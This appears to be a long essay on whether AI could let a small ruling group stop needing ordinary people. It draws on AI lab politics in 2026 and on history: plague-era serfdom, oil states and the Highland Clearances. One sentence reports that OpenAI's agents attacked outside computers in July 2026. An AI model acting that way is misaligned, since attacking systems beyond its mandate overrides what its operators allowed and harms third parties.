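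Governments have begun to share control over access to AI. According to a Hindustan Times column, the US executive branch has reviewed proposed releases since June 2026 and intervened firmly over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such reviews can protect the public from a reckless company, but they also mean that officials and executives together decide what everyone else may use. A government could later use them to keep powerful AI from its opposition. The column also predicts that the national security state will absorb the best AI if the laboratories cannot sell it.

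Competition and safety can conflict. Several heads of AI laboratories now want to coordinate how fast they advance, but companies that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking competition law. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising them on that risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to capture the regulation meant for them. An agreement to slow down might prevent one company from getting far ahead, but it might also protect the few leading companies from newcomers.

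### Why adoption may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations keeping most of the control. They also expect controlling AI to become a growing part of many jobs.

Narayanan restated the argument in July 2026 in a conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users experiment, and organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage is the slowest. For example, when factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, they gained little because the old belts and shafts still determined where each machine stood. It took about 40 years to work out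 that electricity could carry power anywhere in a building, and to redesign factories, training and labour law accordingly.

Unreliability is one present obstacle. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. A company could use the first agent but would be very reluctant to use the second, yet ordinary tests give both the same score. Narayanan's team measured agents' consistency, robustness, ability to recognise their own errors, and how much damage those errors do. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

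His main test case is software engineering, where AI has advanced furthest. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI already writes most code and that the number of software engineers is still growing. Writing code was only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, then check it, install it and take responsibility for it, and this work has expanded to fill the time saved. Narayanan adds that the number of radiologists has grown too, a decade after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that they would nearly disappear.

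Figures on adoption mostly support him, though they vary a great deal with the question.

- The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organisations surveyed used AI for at least one business function in 2025.
- When the Census Bureau asked American firms, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026.
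- Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, also cited by The National, found that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025.
- McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

Many firms have tried AI, but far fewer have reorganised around it. The rise from 27% to 40% in one year suggests large companies may not need 40 years to do so.

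Critics doubt that the past is a good guide. The blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. If it can, AI will also take over the deciding and checking that now keep engineers busy. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train AI on the recordings. Mounk raised a related objection with Narayanan, that new companies built around AI from the start might not need to reorganise slowly.

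Narayanan accepts that AI that improves itself could cause a sudden break with past patterns, but he doubts that any laboratory achievement would quickly put everyone out of work. New medicines would still need long trials, and he expects self-improvement to work best on qualities machines can easily check, such as speed, and less well on creativity. His team has tested agents on research problems that scientists had worked on but not yet published. In the first two case studies, released in the summer of 2026, agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who knew the problems rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list this in *At a glance* as early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are weak evidence, especially when models improve every few months.

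Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194*, however, that many forecasters who follow the laboratories brought their forecasts forward after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 on how far AI was accelerating AI research. He thinks self-improving superintelligence could arrive within a year, but also that readers should be ready for 2029 to look mostly normal.

Even if Narayanan is right that the economy will adopt AI slowly, this may protect the majority less than it seems to. A ruling group only needs AI in a few organisations that it controls, and it can order those to adopt it. AI laboratories have adopted their own tools much faster than their customers have. If the rest of society takes decades to catch up, the gap in power could widen in the meantime. A ruler who does not mind arresting the wrong people could also tolerate higher error rates than a hospital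 could.

Narayanan thinks ordinary policy can cope with AI if it becomes faster, but he concedes that policymakers took well over a decade to respond to the effects of social media. His position is also compatible with the worry about concentrated power. He calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned, because it would harm human dignity and democratic government. He thinks people can still prevent this through policy and politics, but they would have to act while they have leverage.

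### What AI company employees could ask for in 2026

Some of the workers with the most leverage are employed by the AI companies. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number soon reached 1,171. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, so some signatories were themselves close to being part of a possible ruling group.

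The letter's signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They noted that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the letter, which requested the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

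The employees who signed the 2026 letter made no threats. A threat had worked at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees said they might leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. Even without a threat, employers who compete for a small number of researchers have good reason to listen when a thousand employees agree in public.

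Several of the things the signatories wanted began to happen. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had written beside his signature that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, coordinating the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with China. The New Indian Express reported that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within 48 hours. Mowshowitz reports that by December OpenAI had agreed to admit some form of embedded evaluator and had proposed a public measure of progress that might help with pacing.

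The letter probably deserves little credit for this. OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers earlier in July, and Amodei built his essay around that incident. The letter may have helped by showing executives that their staff would support restraint.

The signatories had less success with the government they addressed. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay. Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI later in September, but this falls far short of tools for controlling the pace of research. One reason is that nobody knows how to check compliance. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where AI is training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

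The employees' leverage may not last. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, and that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they deserve some caution. OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. It announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", but people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

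For now, a mass resignation would badly damage either company. Restrepo's model, like the one Kulveit and colleagues present, suggests that the remaining human researchers may even become more valuable until AI learns the last of their tasks. The letter was about the automation of AI research, which would also remove the signatories' power to make such requests. If AI came to do nearly all of that research, their employers would lose very little by ignoring the same letter from the same 1,171 people.

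## Does being needed as workers protect people?

If rulers look after the people they need, workers should fare better when labour is scarce, and citizens should fare worse when their government has another source of income and does not need to tax them. Plague and serfdom in Europe provide evidence on the first prediction, and oil states on the second.

### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed between a third and a half of the population. Land and buildings survived, so each remaining worker had more to work with, and employers had fewer people to choose from. But workers did not gain at once. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) reports that crops stood unharvested, prices rose by 27% in two years, and real wages (what a day's pay could buy) fell by about 20%. The government also capped wages in 1349 and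 again in 1351. The caps held wages down during the 1350s but gradually lost their effect, and by 1400 real wages were far above their pre-plague level.

Serfdom faded more slowly. A serf owed his lord labour or payments and could not lawfully leave the estate without permission. After the plague, though, he could slip away to a town, or to another lord who needed tenants for his empty farms and asked few questions. By about 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England.

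The idea that scarcity empowers workers fits England better than most places. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% in two years, but the authorities held down farm labourers' pay and fined those who left to look for better work. Jedwab and colleagues report that real wages fell until the end of the century in Spain, which had been short of people even before the plague. East of the river Elbe, in Prussia, Brandenburg and Poland, peasants who had been among the freest in Europe became serfs over the following centuries.

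### Why scarce workers may lose their freedom

When workers are scarce, employers have a reason to raise wages, but also a reason to force people to work. *The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) begins with a country where good land is free to anyone who farms it. A landowner there has to pay a hired man as much as the man could make on his own farm, which leaves the landowner nothing. He can live off other people's work only if somebody stops them from leaving. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three.

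He took the idea from Russian history. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars that it could not pay for out of taxes, so it gave its soldiers estates. An estate without peasants produced no income, and many peasants left for better soil after Moscow began conquering the Volga region in 1552. The greatest lords favoured free movement because they could attract the remaining peasants with privileges and protection. Lesser landowners wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did, so that by 1650 Russian peasants, who had been free a century earlier, were serfs.

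Domar also explains why an owner might keep slaves even if free workers would produce more. Suppose a free worker produces goods worth 12 and earns 10, while a slave produces 8 and costs 3 to keep. The country would be richer with free workers, but the owner makes 5 from the slave and would make only 2 from the free worker. This changes if the population grows until free workers earn barely enough to live on. Hiring a person then costs little more than owning one, so owners can free their slaves as long as the freed workers stay poor.

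Domar acknowledged a serious gap in his theory. Free land leads to serfdom only if a government helps the landowners, and he could not explain when a government would do so. He therefore conceded that his theory did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England after the plague.

### Power between lords and peasants

The historian Robert Brenner thought the missing factor was the balance of power between classes. In *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), he pointed out that population had fallen in both halves of the continent, yet peasants became free in the west and serfs in the east. The fall in population alone could not explain such opposite results.

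When the plague made labour expensive, English lords responded by making it harder for serfs to leave. They charged more for permission, demanded more guarantors for the serfs' return and limited how long they could stay away. Whether the lords could enforce these rules depended on the conflicts that followed, and in the end they could not. A century earlier, peasants around Paris had won fixed rents in the most crowded part of France, even though a growing population should have strengthened landlords.

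Brenner attributes the difference between east and west partly to how well peasants could organise. Many western villages had long managed their own common land and fought their lords over it. In the east, lords had directed much of the settlement, and villagers had less practice acting together.

Without this evidence, Brenner's argument would risk being circular. If the only sign that peasants were strong is that they won, their strength cannot explain why they won. He probably still separates the peasants' power from their numbers too sharply, because a lord with half his farms empty has more to lose when the remaining peasants refuse to work.

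### When scarcity helps and when it hurts

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines these ideas in a model where a shortage of workers can either reduce or increase coercion. An employer offers a worker a job and chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusing worse for the worker, including guards, courts that favor the employer and confiscated identity papers. If the worker's best alternative is worth *u* and refusing the job would cause him harm *g*, he will accept any offer worth at least *u* − *g*.

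The employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds, and the chance of success, *a*, depends on the worker's effort. In the main case,

wage after success = *u* − *g* + compensation for effort.

Each unit of *g* lowers this wage by one unit, so guns save the employer *a* × *g* on average. The harder the worker tries, the more often the employer has to pay him, and the more the employer saves by threatening him. An employer wants more effort when the output is worth more and when the worker's alternatives are poor. He therefore uses more force when there is a bigger gap between

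value of the output − *u*.

A shortage of workers can increase both parts of this gap. Fewer workers produce less grain, so each bushel sells for more, but towns and other employers also offer workers more. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same plague could have opposite effects.

| | Before the plague | After it, with strong towns | After it, with weak towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the worker's output | 10 | 13 | 14 |
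| Worker's best alternative | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Gap | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Employer's use of force | | Falls | Rises |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the middle column and eastern Europe the last one. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western demand for eastern grain was high when the east's population fell.

The model also implies that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. The worker ends up with exactly *u* − *g*, however much he produces, and a more productive employer has more reason to increase *g*. Learning skills he could use elsewhere protects him by raising *u*, but learning skills that only his current employer can use may leave him worse off, because it gives that employer more reason to coerce him.

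Research on eastern Europe supports this part of the model. Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, used 1757 records to study 11,670 villages (11,349 in their full paper, *Was Domar Right?*) in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. In most villages, 10% more land per household was associated with 2 to 3.4% more forced labour by people working alone and 5 to 10% more by people working with animals. The effect weakened where labour was extremely scarce, since serfs needed most of their time to feed themselves. Nearby towns did almost nothing to reduce forced labour. They offered serfs few ways to escape it because they often restricted village crafts that competed with their own citizens.

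Records from one year cannot establish cause, because heavy labour duties might have driven people away and left more land for those who stayed. *Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) addresses this problem by studying three plagues in Estonia between 1605 and 1712. Deaths varied greatly from place to place, and Raster finds no link between the number of deaths and earlier local conditions. Thousands of records of what serfs owed their lords show that more deaths led to more forced labour for the survivors, especially where they had few alternatives. The German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways, who were easy to identify because they spoke Estonian.

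Both studies cover places where serfs had little chance of leaving. They are good evidence that a shortage of workers can increase coercion, but they do not test the claim that strong towns freed serfs in the west.

### People who were needed and enslaved

Slaves were also needed as workers. In 1860 the nearly four million people enslaved in the United States had a market value of about $3 billion, by common estimates more than the country had invested in railways and factories together. This value gave owners a reason to feed them and to hunt them down if they escaped, but owners still whipped them and sold their children.

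Being needed as workers has not always kept people alive. Ships landed about a million enslaved Africans in Jamaica, though traders sold some of them on to other colonies. Only about 310,000 enslaved people lived in Jamaica when Britain abolished slavery in 1834. Planters there needed enslaved workers, but while the slave trade lasted they could replace anyone they worked to death. The Congo Free State also killed great numbers of the people whose labour it depended on.

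Being needed as workers is not always enough to protect people. A ruler who needs people's work has a reason to treat them well if they can refuse or leave, but if they can't, he has a reason to keep it that way. English peasants after the plague were needed and had somewhere else to go, while slaves were needed but had nowhere to go. A master can take away workers' bargaining power without making their work any less valuable to him.

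The effect of full automation is therefore less simple than that view implies. By Bales's reasoning, nobody would gain from forced labour if machines did everything more cheaply. In the model, the gap would close because the value of the output had collapsed. But people's alternatives would collapse too, since no other employer would want them. Like Domar's freed slaves, they would be safe from forced labour because their work was worth so little.

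### States that live on oil

A government that lives on oil money has less need to tax its citizens, and so less need to bargain with them. It can spend the money on jobs and subsidies to win support, and on police and soldiers. Oil can also make a country rich without creating the educated, organised workforce that has often demanded a say in government elsewhere. Political scientists use these mechanisms to explain why such "rentier states" might be less democratic.

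They disagree about how such states otherwise treat people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length, describe two opposing predictions, each of which has come true in some cases. One is that rulers will use oil money to keep the whole population content. The other is that rulers will keep the money for a small circle and neglect everyone else, since they do not need a productive population to grow rich.

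Michael Ross tested the claim about democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He compared their scores on a ten-point democracy scale with their fuel exports as a share of GDP, controlling for income, religion, each country's score five years earlier and other factors. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points.

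Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries such as Kuwait and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Bad government could also cause dependence on oil, since a country whose rulers ruin every other industry will have little else to export. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) therefore used data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, to test whether individual countries became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. It also compared resource-rich countries with resource-poor ones in the same region. It found no evidence that resources made countries more authoritarian, and many of its estimates suggested a small benefit to democracy.

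Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data and methods. They argued that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and prices soared. When they allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after this change, they found that oil had made autocracies less likely to become democratic only since about 1980. In a simpler comparison, Ross's book *The Oil Curse* (2012) reports that oil producers in the developing world had become 50% more likely to be autocracies than countries without oil.

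Andersen and Ross have the better case on the rentier theory, because it concerns money that rulers control, and an average over two centuries mixes this money with profits that went to shareholders in London and New York. But the period since 1980 is short, and many of the autocracies that survived it are neighbours in the Middle East, which may have stayed undemocratic for other reasons. Even if they are right, their result is mainly about autocracies that survived, and is weaker evidence on whether oil destroys existing democracies. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in *The Intelligence Curse*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that relatively democratic countries did not.

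That result gives some hope to democracies that expect to grow rich from AI, but Venezuela is a reason for caution. It was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it remained one for about four decades before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democratic institutions. None of these studies measures how well governments treated people, so they cannot settle whether oil leads to neglect.

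### Norway, Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Three oil states show how differently governments can treat people whose taxes they need less.

| | Government when oil exports began | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Democracy | 3 |
| Oman | Absolute monarchy | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | 109 |

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts and little corruption, when a company found a large oil field off its coast in 1969. The state saves its oil income in a fund that *The Intelligence Curse* values at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Governments aim to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, and voters can remove a government that misuses the fund. But most of the state's revenue comes from other sources, so Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes. Its success shows that a democracy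 can manage a large oil income, but not that one would survive if it needed nothing from its citizens.

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, has had the same president, Teodoro Obiang, since 1979. Foreign companies began producing large amounts of oil off its coast in the 1990s and needed few local workers. Between 1995 and 2014 the country's resource income was slightly above $8,000 per person a year, about the same as Oman's. Obiang's circle kept control of the money. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that health and education had received only 2 to 3% of the budget in the years for which it had figures. That same year a French court convicted Obiang's son, his vice-president, of embezzlement. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang for many years, so even his safety depended partly on foreigners.

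Oman did far better for its citizens. In 1971, 159 of every 1,000 children born there died young. By 2010 nine did, compared with an average of 32 for the Middle East. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI, names Oman as a rentier state where most citizens live in abject poverty. The fall in child deaths makes the claim about poverty very hard to believe.

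The comparison with Equatorial Guinea is a little unfair, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967 and had almost thirty more years to spend the income. Equatorial Guinea also started from a worse position, with a child death rate of 263 in 1971, which explains part of the later gap. But its rate was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010, after about fifteen years of oil wealth.

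Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to rulers' fear of rebellion. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, during a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and spent heavily on public services to win people over. If they are right, Omanis got hospitals more because they could threaten the sultan's rule than because their labour was valuable.

### Needed in the Gulf but badly treated

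Foreigners make up about two-fifths of Oman's population and do most of the work in its private sector, so Omani companies need them at least as much as they need citizens. But the country's minimum wage, 325 rials a month (about $845), applies only to Omanis. In 2016 Human Rights Watch published interviews with 59 foreign women who worked in Omani homes. Almost all of them said their employers had taken their passports, and many described unpaid wages or long days without rest. The organisation looked for women who had suffered abuse, so the interviews cannot show how common it was, but they do show what employers could do to workers whose permission to live in the country depended on their employer.

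A reform in the United Arab Emirates gives a rough idea of how much being able to leave an employer is worth to workers. Before 2011, a foreign worker whose contract had ended usually needed the employer's permission to take another job in the country. The government then dropped this requirement. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared workers whose contracts ended before and after the change. The reform raised earnings by about 10%, and fewer workers left the country. Employers needed the same work as before, but had to pay more for it because workers could go to a competitor. They also hired fewer people from abroad and offered them lower pay, so some of the gain came at the expense of workers who had not yet arrived.

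Their numbers do not protect these workers either, because numbers help people only if they can act together without being singled out and punished. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners, but the authorities can deport anyone who organises a strike. Norwegians are a much smaller group than the foreign workers of the Gulf, yet they can vote out a government, form unions and take the state to court.

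Citizenship explains who gets state services better than being needed as a worker does. Omanis have a claim to services that foreigners in Oman lack, even when the foreigners do more of the work. In Qatar, generosity to citizens is also cheap because they are only about a tenth of the population. But rulers can take citizenship away. Kuwait has long given its citizens free health care and subsidised housing. Since 2024, the year the emir suspended parliament, it has taken citizenship away from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage.

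The people of Equatorial Guinea are also citizens, but they have gained very little from it because they have no institutions that can make the government share its income. Oman's citizens benefited from a ruler who had reason to fear them when he began spending. Norwegians are the only people in these comparisons with secure legal means to remove the government itself, and they had those means before their country produced oil.

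### How far oil can stand in for AI

AI could give a ruling group what oil gives Obiang, a large income that does not depend on most people's work. Oil states still need workers and guards, but many of these states hire foreigners, who have few ties to the citizens and can be sent home. Needing foreign engineers gives a ruler no reason to build schools for his own people. An AI workforce would make rulers need their citizens' work even less.

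A ruler gains little from oil until somebody abroad buys it. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations banned almost all trade with Iraq, and its oil income collapsed. A ruling group could use much of what its AI produced without selling anything. For now, it would still need advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Foreign suppliers might therefore have some of the influence over it that foreign buyers have over an oil state. That influence would shrink if the group learned to make its own chips.

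Many oil states also rely on other countries for protection. Kuwait's ruling family fled the Iraqi invasion and returned only because a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. Protectors can demand that rulers treat their people better, though they often prefer cheap oil and military bases. A ruling group that could defend its territory with AI would be free to ignore such demands.

Unlike oil, AI might do officials' work as well as fund their pay, which would make it easier for a ruler both to provide for people and to control them. Equatorial Guinea lacked doctors, teachers and administrators, so it could not have built a good health service quickly even if Obiang had wanted one. Capable AI could let a willing ruler overcome that shortage at little expense, but it could also let an unwilling one collect information and enforce his orders without educating a class of officials who might one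 day oppose him.

Oil also leaves people's labour valuable in other countries. Someone who leaves Equatorial Guinea can still find work in Spain. Leaving protected English peasants and helped foreign workers in the Emirates. If AI could do nearly all work everywhere, leaving would help people much less, even if borders stayed open, because they would have little to offer another country. Its government would also have less reason to let them in.

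People who could no longer sell their work might still occupy land that the ruling group wanted. In Domar's crowded country, landowners lose interest in owning people because land has become the scarce resource. They can live on rent and choose which tenants stay. Those landowners still need tenants to pay the rent, but a ruling group that needed the land for data centres, mines or power stations would not.

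## What much stronger groups did to the people beneath them

In the late eighteenth century, landlords in the Scottish Highlands found that sheep were more profitable than tenants, and over the following decades they evicted tens of thousands of people. Conquerors elsewhere took land, labour or both from peoples who could do little to stop them. Carvalho considers the effect of colonialism on indigenous societies the closest precedent for his worst scenario. Its value as a precedent depends on what the stronger side wanted and what threats it faced.

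| Weaker side | Did the stronger side want their labour? | Did it want their land? | What harm could they do in return? | Main harms they suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highland tenants before 1815 | Yes, as soldiers and seaweed gatherers | Yes, for sheep | Little, beyond emigrating or rioting | Dispossession, usually with resettlement |
| Highland tenants, 1815–1860 | Hardly | Yes | Little until the 1880s | Dispossession, some neglect |
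| California's native peoples, 1846–1873 | Yes, but less as settlers arrived | Yes | Very little | Killing, dispossession, exploitation, neglect |
| People of the Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Yes | Mainly for its rubber | Flight and local revolts | Exploitation, killing |
| Māori, 1840–1872 | Not much | Yes | A long and expensive war | Dispossession, killing in war |
| Peoples of central Mexico, from 1519 | Yes | Some of it | A great deal until 1521, much less later | Killing, exploitation, dispossession |

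The table leaves out loss of say because none of these peoples had much say in the decisions that hurt them.

### Chiefs, tenants and sheep

Highland chiefs and their tenants spoke Gaelic, often shared a surname and believed they had a common ancestor. A chief gave his clansmen land and protection, and they paid him rent and fought for him. The clansmen thought this gave them a permanent right to live on clan land, but Scottish law never recognised it. Most small tenants had no lease, so a landlord needed only a writ from the local sheriff court to evict them.

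In 1746 the British army crushed the last rising in support of the exiled Stuart kings, and the state ended the chiefs' private armies. The Scottish historian Devine (1987) calls this an essential precondition for what followed, because chiefs could now treat land as a source of income instead of soldiers. But he warns against making too much of the date, since the state had been extending its control over the Highlands for more than a century and most estates did not change greatly until at least twenty years after the defeat. Cameron (2015), in *The Highland Clearances*, adds that the Duke of Argyll was already letting some land to the highest bidder in 1737.

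In Devine's account, the growth of markets mattered more than the defeat. Britain's industrial towns wanted wool and meat, and sheep farmers from the south could pay far more for a glen than the families who lived in it. On the Glengarry estate, total rent rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802. Sheep farming needed very few people, usually one shepherd for every 600 sheep. It also needed the low ground where tenants grew their crops, because the flocks could not survive winter on the hills.

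Between 1807 and 1821 the Sutherland estate removed nearly 10,000 people to make way for sheep. The county had about 15,000 sheep in 1811 and 130,000 in 1820, enough to employ roughly 220 shepherds. The estate's agents destroyed the roofs of empty houses so that nobody could return. An old woman died after an eviction in 1814, and prosecutors charged one of the agents, Patrick Sellar, with culpable homicide. Sellar had himself leased one of the new sheep farms, on land it was his job to clear. A court acquitted him, and Cameron thinks a conviction might have changed how other landlords behaved.

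### From keeping people in to sending them away

Landlords still wanted the people they moved out of the glens. They settled many of them on the coast, on plots called crofts that were too small to support them, so that the crofters had to earn money as well. Much of the work was gathering and burning seaweed for kelp, an alkali used to make soap and glass. By 1815 the industry employed 25,000 to 30,000 people, and most of the profit went to landlords. Landlords also raised regiments by promising land to recruits, and nearly 75,000 Highlanders joined the army between 1756 and 1815. The population of the four main Highland counties grew from about 193,000 in 1755 to 310,000 in 1831, despite the evictions.

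Being useful brought these people little freedom. When many of them began leaving for North America, landlords lobbied for an act of 1803 that made the voyage more expensive, claiming to be worried about conditions on the ships. Like Domar's Russian landowners, the landlords wanted workers and tried to stop them from leaving.

Peace in 1815 ended the demand for soldiers and exposed kelp to foreign competition. A ton of kelp sold for about £10 in 1810 but only £3 13s in 1828. Crofters now had too little land to feed themselves and no wages to make up the difference, so they came to depend on potatoes. Blight destroyed the crop in 1846 and kept returning for ten years.

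By then landlords wanted people to leave. They offered many tenants a choice between eviction alone and eviction with a paid passage overseas, and about 10,000 people went to British North America with landlords' help between 1846 and 1856. A charitable society helped another 5,000 reach Australia. Parliament had reformed the poor law in 1845, and landlords, who paid for most relief, feared that they would soon have to support healthy people without work. Cameron considers this fear an obvious reason for the new evictions. The evictions are a worrying precedent for plans to protect people with a legal right to an income, because whoever has to support people who earn nothing for him may prefer to get rid of them.

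Some landlords spent heavily to help. The Duke of Sutherland paid for relief on his own estate. Walter Frederick Campbell, who owned most of the island of Islay, went bankrupt after feeding his tenants, and so did Norman MacLeod of MacLeod on Skye. Charities also raised large sums, and officials threatened to bill landlords who did too little. Far fewer people died in the Highlands than in Ireland, where the same blight killed about a million. Devine's *Climax of clearance* describes how the Highlands escaped mass starvation but the famine set off evictions on an unprecedented scale.

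The generous landlords could still lose their land. By the end of the 1850s more than two-thirds of Highland estates had changed hands, mostly because of debt. Trustees of a bankrupt estate had a legal duty to its creditors but not to its tenants, and buyers from outside the Highlands had no clan ties to them. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar, that people who resist economic pressure will lose their place to people who do not. But famine relief was only one cause of the landlords' debt, since they had been living beyond their means for generations.

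### The right to stay

Tenants resisted more often than popular legend suggests. In 1792 they tried to drive all the sheep out of Ross-shire, and in 1849 more than 600 people opposed an eviction at Sollas in North Uist. Such protests delayed some evictions and prevented a few, but they stayed local, and landlords could usually call on the police or the army.

Crofters on Skye occupied grazing land in 1882 and fought the police who came to arrest them, starting the unrest known as the Crofters' War. The government sent a gunboat and later appointed a royal commission. Crofters got the vote in 1885 when the franchise was widened, and they replaced most of the landlords who held Highland seats in Parliament. The Crofters Holdings Act of June 1886 gave them security of tenure and a tribunal to set fair rents.

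It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Cameron thinks the new members had little influence on the bill, and the government had already made similar concessions to Irish tenants in 1881. Devine partly credits public sympathy, which newspaper reports of the evictions had helped create. The act came some thirty years after the worst evictions. It gave crofters no additional land and left out the cottars, the poorest people on the estates, who had little or no land to secure.

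### Why historians disagree about the evictions

John Prebble's 1963 popular history argues that the chiefs betrayed their clans in the clearances. According to the London Review of Books' *The Scottish Clearances*, academic historians tended to dismiss Prebble as partisan and simplistic, though Devine has been kinder to him. As the Dublin Review of Books' *Cruelty, Grievance, Denial* (2007) discusses, Eric Richards sees the clearances as the most painful of several attempts to solve the real problem of a growing population on poor land. Devine points out that Highlanders were often destitute before the evictions began.

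Historians also disagree about why nearly 30,000 Highlanders left for North America in the years of peace between 1763 and 1815. Some call this a people's clearance, in which tenants rejected their landlords' plans and chose to go. Others think fear of those plans left the tenants little choice.

These disputes are mostly about how much blame landlords deserve. Even if Richards is right that the old economy could not have lasted, tenants had almost no power over what replaced it. Evicted tenants could fare better where farms still needed their labour. In the south and east of the Highlands, landlords also evicted small tenants, but the larger farms that took over the land grew crops and hired labourers. Many evicted people found work there, and Devine judges that they suffered less than people in the sheep districts. Better soil and closer towns must explain some of the difference.

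Goodwill based on kinship did not prevent the evictions. Alexander MacDonell of Glengarry presented himself as the last true Highland chief while evicting his own clansmen. But by the 1840s many landlords were outsiders, and some of the people who wrote about the Highlands or managed estates there, including Sellar, thought Gaels were an inferior race. The clearances are strong evidence that rulers may dispossess their own people once something else pays better, but much weaker evidence that rulers may kill them. Richards found no death he could attribute directly to the physical act of eviction, although the case against Sellar remains disputed.

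### California, 1846 to 1873

The Native population of California fell from about 150,000 in 1846, when American forces took the territory from Mexico, to 30,000 in 1873. These figures come from *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, the USC Shoah Foundation's summary of a lecture by the historian.

At first the newcomers needed Indians' labor. Before the discovery of gold in 1848, only 13,000 to 14,000 non-Indians lived in California, and Indians did almost all the farm work. *Unholy Traffic in Human Blood and Souls* (Madley 2014) recounts that American officers banned slavery but ordered every Indian in the settlements to find an employer and not to leave that employer without permission. John Sutter, one of the largest landowners, wanted his overseer to punish Indian livestock thieves severely. But in a letter quoted by the historian Albert Hurtado, Sutter advised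 against wiping Indians out, because landowners would do better to save them "for labor".

The gold rush brought more than 360,000 newcomers to California by 1860. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, Indians lost their work on ranches and farms as white labourers arrived. This case resembles automation more than any other here, because new workers made the existing ones dispensable in about ten years. The newcomers also wanted the land, and Indians could do little to defend it.

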